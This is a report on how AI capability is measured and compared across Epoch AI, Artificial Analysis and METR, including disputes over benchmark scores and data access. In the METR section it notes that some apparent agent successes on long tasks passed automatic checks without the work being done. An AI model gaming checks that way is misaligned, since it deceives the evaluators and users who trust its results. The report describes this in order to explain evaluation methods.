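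Epoch AI expects the growth of agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the capacity of the total stock grew 4.6-fold. The step from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large for agent work. By the same index, the VR200 from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will be equal to about 2.2 GB300s, whereas the GB300 was equal to eight H200s.

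## How capable AI models are: several scores for the same models

Three trackers publish regularly updated measures of AI capability that cover many of the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a model's general ability from its scores on dozens of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests that the company runs itself. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of human work.

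### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models that both score 0% on a benchmark may differ a lot in ability, and so may two that both score near 100%. Any one benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models only during the short time when their scores fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the ECI. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and Google DeepMind researchers worked on it.

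The method gives every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises from there. On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts from the score that guessing would give.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and their difficulties are 140 and 170. A model with an ECI of 160 should score 98% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. A model with an ECI of 170 should score almost 100% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. The ten-point gain in ECI should therefore add less than 2 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one.

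A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. This only works if the results overlap. For example, Epoch AI can place a hard new benchmark on the scale because some models have been tested on both that benchmark and older ones.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change any expected score. Doubling every value and halving every slope would not change them either. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the zero point and the unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that a single value means nothing alone, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

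Epoch AI refits all ECI values when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. A copied figure therefore needs a date, as with the restated prices for renting chips. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro has a value of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is as wide as half a year of progress at the recent pace, so the ECI is a poor way to rank two models released a month apart.

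In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the ECI to a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with an assumption about the plausible range of each unknown value and narrows that range as data come in. This gives steadier results for AI models with few scores, but their results also depend most on the starting assumptions.

The scores that go into the index can be biased because developers may publish only their good results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more. If so, closed models lead by more than the index shows. The index can also understate specialized models, since a model that is excellent at mathematics and weak elsewhere may get a low ECI. For this reason, Epoch AI also publishes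 separate versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

Other groups can reuse the method with their own data. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fitted a similar index to a mix of internal and public tests when it assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's, because the scale depends on the benchmarks used in the fit. But if both indexes began rising faster in the same months, Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks would be an unlikely explanation for the change.

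### Artificial Analysis's weighted average

The Intelligence Index has a simpler formula:

index = Σ (weightᵢ × scoreᵢ)

Each score ranges from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine tests in version 5.0.1. The last column below is each test's weight divided by its number of tasks, which shows how much one task can move the index.

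| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of files | 15% | 91 | Varies |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for invented answers | 15% | 3,000 | 0.005 |
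| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer tasks on a command line | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| CritPt, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| AutomationBench | Office work across several apps | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |

One CritPt problem counts as much as 33 AutomationBench tasks. The 176 tasks in CritPt and the two terminal tests make up 35% of the index. Artificial Analysis runs these tests three or five times per model, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores but doesn't make the tasks more representative.

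AA-Briefcase scores models through head-to-head comparisons instead of a simple percentage. AI judges choose the better of two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. An advantage of 400 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven, adds three points to the index. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also make most of the top-ranked models in the index. Artificial Analysis uses judges from all three so that no company's models benefit from a judge's preference for its own family.

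The index's main advantage over the ECI is that one company runs every test on every model under the same rules, but those rules change between versions. In June 2026 the top score was 60, for Claude Fable 5 on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In August it was 63, for Claude Opus 5 on version 4.1.1. By late November the index was on version 5.0.1, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that several leading models were tied at 62. Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests with harder ones, so a chart of these three scores would wrongly show progress stopping in the autumn of 2026.

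Artificial Analysis reported that even the small update in August raised scores slightly, because it included new AI graders. Part of the rise from 60 to 63 may therefore come from the change in grading.

The tie at 62 also depends on how much the models reason before they answer, which developers let users choose. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its highest reasoning setting and tied its rivals one step lower.

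### METR's time horizon

METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks, and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

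The same curve gives the horizon at any success rate. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the model should succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 98% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. The 98% horizon is the relevant one for Kwa's objection that some work is worth automating only if the model almost never fails. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high rates because they would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

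This measure is the easiest of the three to picture because it is in hours, but that also makes it the easiest to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI agents usually finish them faster. The model doesn't have an even chance on every such task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

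The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can check the result, and the people who did them didn't already know the project. METR compares them to what a new hire could do in the same time. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

By 2026 METR's suite had few tasks long enough to be difficult for the best models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are therefore unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, typically because the model satisfied the automatic check without doing the work. METR looks for these cases, but this requires human reviewers, and a full evaluation takes one to two weeks.

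The figures also change after publication. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. As of August 2026, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and its newest entry was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from May. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a full record of the most capable models.

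### The trends side by side

| Measure | Unit | Recent trend | Main limit on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Points, with two models fixed at 130 and 150 | About 14 points a year since September 2024 | Past values change with each refit |
| Intelligence Index | 0 to 100 | Top scores of 60, 63 and at least 62 between June and November 2026 | Each figure comes from a different version |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Doubling about every 130 days since 2023 | Unreliable above 16 hours |

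Epoch AI's ECI figure begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

METR's trend depends on which tasks it uses. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). That means the horizon grows about 4.6-fold a year by the old suite and 6.9-fold by the new one. The old estimate had an interval of 129 to 211 days, which just includes the new figure, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who treated the old trend as settled would have expected much slower progress.

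At the end of 2025, Epoch AI compared the ECI with METR's time horizon. It found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI called the two results consistent, and both show progress accelerating in 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

The two measures give different sizes for the acceleration, 90% and 40%. When the ECI came out, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. If that ratio had held throughout, both measures would show the same percentage acceleration. Either the ratio changed or at least one of the estimates is rough, and the estimates probably are rough because there were so few leading models before 2024.

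The exchange rate of five points per doubling seems to fit the recent period better. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's figure. This match supports the rate less than it seems to, because Epoch AI derived it by comparing the two measures. It mainly suggests that the relationship between them hasn't changed much since then.

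Ho and colleagues combined capability scores with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Errors in either input affect this estimate. In tests on simulated data, their method took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. The real delay would probably be longer, since a real acceleration might build up gradually.

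### Why two evaluators get different scores

All of this rests on scores from individual benchmarks, and evaluators often report different scores for the same model. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-choice, graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. The gap is too large to explain by chance. Epoch AI attributes it to test settings, but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't report their prompts or temperature (how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words).

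A model's score can depend on which answer formats a test accepts. Epoch AI's test requires the model to end with the word "Answer" and a letter. Several small models ignored this format, and the lowest-scoring, open-mistral-7b, got 13%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Artificial Analysis accepts valid variations in format, so the same replies from open-mistral-7b could score higher there. Whether they should depends on the use, since a program that processes a model's output may need an exact format.

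The score also depends on how many tries a model gets and how the evaluator counts them. A model that gets each question right 80% of the time, independently on each try, scores 80% if the evaluator averages over all tries, 33% if the model must be right five times out of five, and almost 100% if one success in five is enough. Artificial Analysis mostly averages, but one of its separate tests, AA-AnalystAgent, requires five out of five.

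Evaluators may also use different questions for the same benchmark. The CritPt score in the Intelligence Index comes from the 40 hardest of the benchmark's 70 problems, so it will normally be lower than a score on the full set. For AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks.

### o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

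Epoch AI suggested several reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time per problem. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290.

The different questions can't fully explain the lower score. A score of 25% on the earlier set means o3 solved 45 problems. If the newer set contained all the earlier problems, those 45 would give o3 a score of 15.5% even if it failed every new one. To score 10%, o3 must have solved fewer of the old problems too.

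So the computing budget, the tools or the model itself must have changed. OpenAI had said in December that its figure came from aggressive settings for computing time. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, had also tested o3 in December, and it reported that the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products. Both FrontierMath scores may well be correct, because OpenAI tested what its technology could do at great expense, while Epoch AI tested what a customer could buy. Anyone who compared OpenAI's December figure with Epoch AI's scores for other companies' models would have overrated the o3 that customers got.

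Such mismatches still occur. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 changed a rival's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78%.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score for finishing a game is lower if it needs more actions than people do. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

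In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the software that ran the test. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of dropping the oldest part of the record, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

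The like-for-like gain is almost threefold. The official 7.8% comes from a different set of games, which ARC Prize keeps partly private, so comparing it with the new 38.3% would overstate the gain as nearly fivefold.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. The dispute then shifted to whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. A setup that treats all models identically can still suit one developer's models better than another's.

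ARC Prize settled the matter by measuring both ways. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model in September, it used its standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
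|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter adds 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. A bigger budget doesn't explain the gap, because the adapter runs cost less at every effort level. The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% also reflects a difference in effort, since it compares maximum effort with a lower level.

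GPT-6.2 showed the same pattern. ARC Prize's results, dated 17 November 2026, list it at 100.00%, a score it got with the adapter. On the standard setup it got 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes. The gap between the setups had narrowed from 37 points to 30 in under three months.

ARC Prize treats the two setups as measuring different things. The standard setup compares models through the same simple interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter score is more useful to a company choosing an AI agent, because the company will use those features. Someone studying whether a model can organise its own memory would learn more from the standard score.

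A list that mixes scores from the two conditions can mislead. ARC Prize's table of results shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, so the benchmark appears to have gone from almost untouched to solved in eight weeks. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% over the same period, which is still remarkable. ARC Prize has said it will label both conditions on its leaderboard, and scores copied elsewhere need to keep those labels.

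### Shared software, formats and government tests

Many of these disputes would take minutes to settle if evaluators published the code that ran the test. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for writing and running tests. An evaluator writes a test as a short program that contains the questions, the prompt, any tools the model may use and the scoring rule. Inspect runs the program on models from different companies and records every exchange.

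Epoch AI uses Inspect for all the benchmarks it runs itself. For GPQA Diamond and a set of school competition problems called MATH Level 5, it adapted versions from Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made tests. It wrote its own Inspect programs for FrontierMath. It publishes these programs, and for GPQA Diamond anyone can read each answer a model gave and how the software scored it. Outsiders can therefore check the 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet line by line, but they can't check the 65% this way without Anthropic's settings.

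Epoch AI keeps the MATH Level 5 records private because of copyright problems. For FrontierMath, it shows only the answers to ten public questions, because developers could train on the rest if it published them.

METR moved to Inspect with its new task suite in January 2026 and retired software it had maintained itself, which saves it work. Artificial Analysis built its own open-source program for running agents, called Stirrup, and publishes many of its prompts. If a benchmark gave very different results in Inspect and Stirrup, that would be a reason to look for a fault in one of them. Two groups that both used Inspect might miss such a fault.

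Groups that use the same software can also choose different settings. Epoch AI uses the default temperature set by a model's developer, while Artificial Analysis normally uses 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others. Epoch AI's published method tests OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, an older interface that OpenAI advises against. This should hardly matter on GPQA Diamond, where each question stands alone and the model has no earlier reasoning to lose. It could matter on SWE-bench Verified, where a model works through a software problem in many steps and could lose its reasoning between them.

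The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study how people test AI, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. It is a common file format for reporting test results, with a public collection of results. Each record includes who ran the test, the model and the settings, and tools can convert logs from Inspect and other programs into the format. A record for Anthropic's GPQA result would have included the temperature that Epoch AI couldn't find. But the format can't make anyone disclose a setting, so it mostly helps with results from groups that were already willing to share, and helps least with the launch-day scores that cause most of the confusion.

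In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. That November, nine governments and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes, which has since changed its name to emphasise measurement.

The network's first joint exercise came closest to a controlled study of the problem. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered safety in about ten languages and then AI agents, including their cyber skills and whether they leak sensitive information. In January 2026 the American centre, CAISI, published draft guidance on running and reporting automated benchmark tests. The guidance is voluntary,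 so a developer can still announce a score without disclosing the prompt, the number of tries or the computing budget.

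## How data passes between groups: open licences, paid data and private agreements

Some trackers publish or sell their data and also work with material they have promised to keep secret. These terms affect who can reuse a measurement and who can find its mistakes.

### One dataset, three publishers

Epoch AI publishes its data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0). Anyone may copy, change or sell the data without asking, as long as they credit Epoch AI. Epoch AI offers most of its databases, including those on models, chips, chip sales and data centres, as files that open in a spreadsheet.

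The 2026 AI Index relies on these files for much of its chapter on research and development. Stanford HAI counted notable models from a 12 February 2026 copy of the database and also used Epoch AI's data on chip speeds, computing capacity and power. Two weeks later, Our World in Data downloaded the chip database for its chart of performance per dollar.

If Epoch AI had entered the wrong speed for the H100, a reader who checked all three institutions would find them agreeing on the wrong figure, because only Epoch AI had copied the speed from Nvidia's datasheet.

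The two compilers still add things that aren't in Epoch AI's files. Our World in Data makes its own selection of chips and adjusts for inflation. Its explanation of the adjustment seems to come from a different chart, because it is about adjusting AI investment and never mentions chips.

The AI Index sorts the models by country, sector and type of release, and finds that 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came from industry. It also makes new estimates from the data, such as 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide for training Grok 4. Errors in Epoch AI's data also affect some of the AI Index's figures. For example, the AI Index estimates the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. It gets this by multiplying the rated power of all the chips sold (11.8 gigawatts) by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. If Epoch AI's chip count were 10% too low, the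 power figure would be about 3 gigawatts too low.

Stanford HAI warns that the list of notable models is incomplete. Epoch AI selects the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or being highly cited. It also keeps adding older models, which can make comparisons between editions misleading. The 2026 edition reports that the number of notable models fell in every major region in 2025. Yet it counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for that year, while the 2025 edition counted 40 and 15 for 2024. Both editions can be right only if Epoch AI has since added enough 2024 models to raise that year's counts above 50 and 30.

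The same thing will probably happen to the 2025 figures, since a new model needs time to collect citations. In the AI Index's count by type of release, the world total fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. If Epoch AI later added four models for 2025 and none for 2024, the fall would become a rise.

Because the licence requires credit, readers can trace a figure to its source, which helps them catch mistakes a compiler has introduced. One AI Index chart of scores on a school mathematics competition combines results from Artificial Analysis with a score from Ai2, the developer of Olmo 3. The chart gives the top score, 95.7%, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. This is almost certainly an error for the much newer Gemini 3 Pro, and anyone can check it against Artificial Analysis.

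Epoch AI also compiles other groups' results. According to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the main page of its benchmarking site includes results from developers and other evaluators as well as its own. A developer's launch-day score can therefore look more independent on that page than it is.

### What two datasets show together

Some reuse combines two sources to produce a result that neither could provide alone. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. This required data on how much text each model processed during a test and what processing that text cost at the time.

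Epoch AI records the number of tokens that models read and write when it runs a benchmark. Artificial Analysis lists what providers charge per token, but doesn't make past prices easy to get. Gundlach and colleagues recovered them from old copies of Artificial Analysis's pages in the Internet Archive, much as AI Impacts had once recovered Passmark's GPU prices. The copies run from April 2024 to November 2025 and contain only the cheapest provider's prices for each model. The cost of a test is then:

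cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

This cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens. If a new model charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens while it reasons, the test costs about five times as much. A short answer from an expensive model can also cost more than a long one from a cheap model.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation to each benchmark:

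log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small gains are hard to make. β₂ measures how the cost changes each year for models with the same score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible buyer would ignore the rest.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval | Data points |
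|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The evidence for software is very weak, because the interval includes factors below 1, which would mean a rise in cost.

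Epoch AI had estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data began in 2024 and so missed the rapid early price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The combined data also show that the price of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each further gain in score took far more tokens. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once the equation held the cost of the test constant. Rising scores therefore reflect both better models and heavier spending, and a reader can't separate the two without the token counts.

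Combining the data was laborious. Gundlach and colleagues dropped results when they couldn't match Epoch AI's name for a model with Artificial Analysis's, and some archived pages wouldn't load. They also left out cases in which a model's price rose, reasoning that this usually happened because a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model. Excluding these cases is reasonable, but it can only make the estimated fall in prices steeper.

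A figure for hardware improvement seems to have changed meaning when one group cited another. To separate the effect of better software from that of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to cost. They found that the price of using these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, citing Rahman's 30%, and got 3.2. They used a divisor of 1.43, which is correct if the cost of a given speed falls by 30% a year. But the title of Rahman's analysis has performance per dollar improving by about 30% a year, which gives a divisor of 1.3 and a result of 3.5.

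The difference is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 6.8. But the same mistake with a quantity that changes faster could matter a lot, since a 50% fall in cost is a 100% improvement in performance per dollar. Outsiders can redo the calculation because Gundlach and colleagues published their data and code.

### What companies sell and what they give away

Gundlach and colleagues call companies like Artificial Analysis valuable because few academics can afford to test many models. Running SWE-bench Verified on a single model can now cost thousands of dollars. But they note that these companies publish only part of the data they collect.

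SemiAnalysis divides open and paid data differently for two of its products. For chip rentals, it publishes the hourly level of its index and an outline of the method, and sells the underlying data to institutions. Outsiders who don't buy that data can't find out why its H100 composite stayed flat in early 2026.

SemiAnalysis' InferenceX project, which measures how fast chips run AI models, is almost entirely open. *About InferenceX* explains that every point on its charts links to a public record of the run that produced it, including the script, software versions, response times and the chip's power use. Anyone can export the results or run the script again. The detailed logs disappear after 90 days, so checking a result after that requires the same hardware, such as a rack of GB300s, which few people have.

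InferenceX also shows how a group can share something useful from private data. Its AgentX test reproduces recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. SemiAnalysis keeps the length of each message, the pauses between messages and the amount of repeated text, but replaces the words with artificial ones. This gives the chip much the same work without making anyone's code public. SemiAnalysis also advises users to choose a dated version of the test data instead of the one it keeps updating, so that people comparing results know they ran the same test. The AI Index's model counts would be easier to compare if everyone who quoted them gave the date of the copy they used.

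SemiAnalysis probably has commercial reasons for treating the two products differently. Its rental price data comes partly from private deals, and clients would have little reason to pay for it if it were free. A speed test is worth more when chip makers trust it and help to run it, and public scripts let rivals check for favouritism. Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI all have chips in the test and appear on SemiAnalysis's list of InferenceX supporters.

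Open data can also draw on paid data. For example, Epoch AI's chip counts use SemiAnalysis's price estimates. Anyone may reuse the counts, but readers have to pay to see how SemiAnalysis estimated the prices.

### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Most of FrontierMath's problems are secret, so outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. In the winter of 2024–25, many people learned that OpenAI was among the holders.

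More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark, and Epoch AI needed money to build it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed from Epoch AI's job adverts that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owns the problems and could see them and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

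Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of the problems. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper included thanks to OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen most of them.

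The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editing tools. Many assumed that nobody outside Epoch AI would see their work. Under the contract, Epoch AI could tell them that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and it told only some of them.

In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about it. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

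Several commenters thought this promise covered too little. A developer that holds a benchmark can test dozens of experimental models on it and keep whichever changes raise the score, so the benchmark can shape the model even if the answers never enter the training data. Other companies did not have this advantage because they got scores from Epoch AI only for finished models. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. This may well be true, but outsiders could not check it, and one of the contributing mathematicians pointed out that they could not have checked a written promise either.

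The held-back problems were supposed to provide that check. Besiroglu described them as a set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score, though he personally believed it. So when OpenAI announced the result, nobody could have tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen.

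Epoch AI did finish the set and used it to check GPT-5.4 Pro's results in 2026. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the research-level tier, OpenAI could see 28 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 completely.

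| | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI's access had helped, the first score in each row should be higher. It is higher in Tiers 1–3 and much lower in Tier 4, but Epoch AI found neither gap statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on unseen problems. Five of the eight problems it solved came from the held-back set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

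These results make wholesale memorisation very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small advantage. With only 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. OpenAI had also seen those 53 questions, so it could in principle have worked out the answers.

Secrecy probably also kept mathematicians from finding many of the errors in the problems sooner, though publishing the problems would have made them useless for testing new models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a month later Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. The benchmark had been in use for a year and a half by then, and scores from before and after that date aren't strictly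 comparable.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised in January 2025 to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states OpenAI's access when it reports FrontierMath scores. Our World in Data republishes the scores with a notice that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

The terms of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks are different as well. FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, consists of questions that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Each question comes with a program that checks proposed answers. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI owns this benchmark outright and sells the checking programs to any buyer. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Epoch AI therefore still receives money from a company whose models it tests, but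 that company's rivals can now buy the same programs.

In September Epoch AI went further and made a whole benchmark public. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, along with all the code for running the test. Solutions will reach training data once people publish them, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

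Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the group's other paid work, which includes projects for Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and the EU's AI Office. Trackers also pay each other. Epoch AI has helped METR build a software benchmark and worked with the AI Index on a report about the cost of AI development. Epoch AI gives the size of most large donations but not of these contracts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on these clients. The donations suggest it depends more on one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given it nearly $48 million since 2022.

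### Access to unreleased models

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but a tracker needs the developer's cooperation to test it earlier, and the developer can set conditions.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the models' release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. For these reasons, METR asked people not to describe it as having audited the models.

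METR now publishes many of its results and labels each report either "Partnership", as with GPT-4.5 and o1-preview, or "No company involvement", as with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. The tokens are worth money, and a company could stop providing them, but the labels at least let readers check whether the two groups of reports differ in tone.

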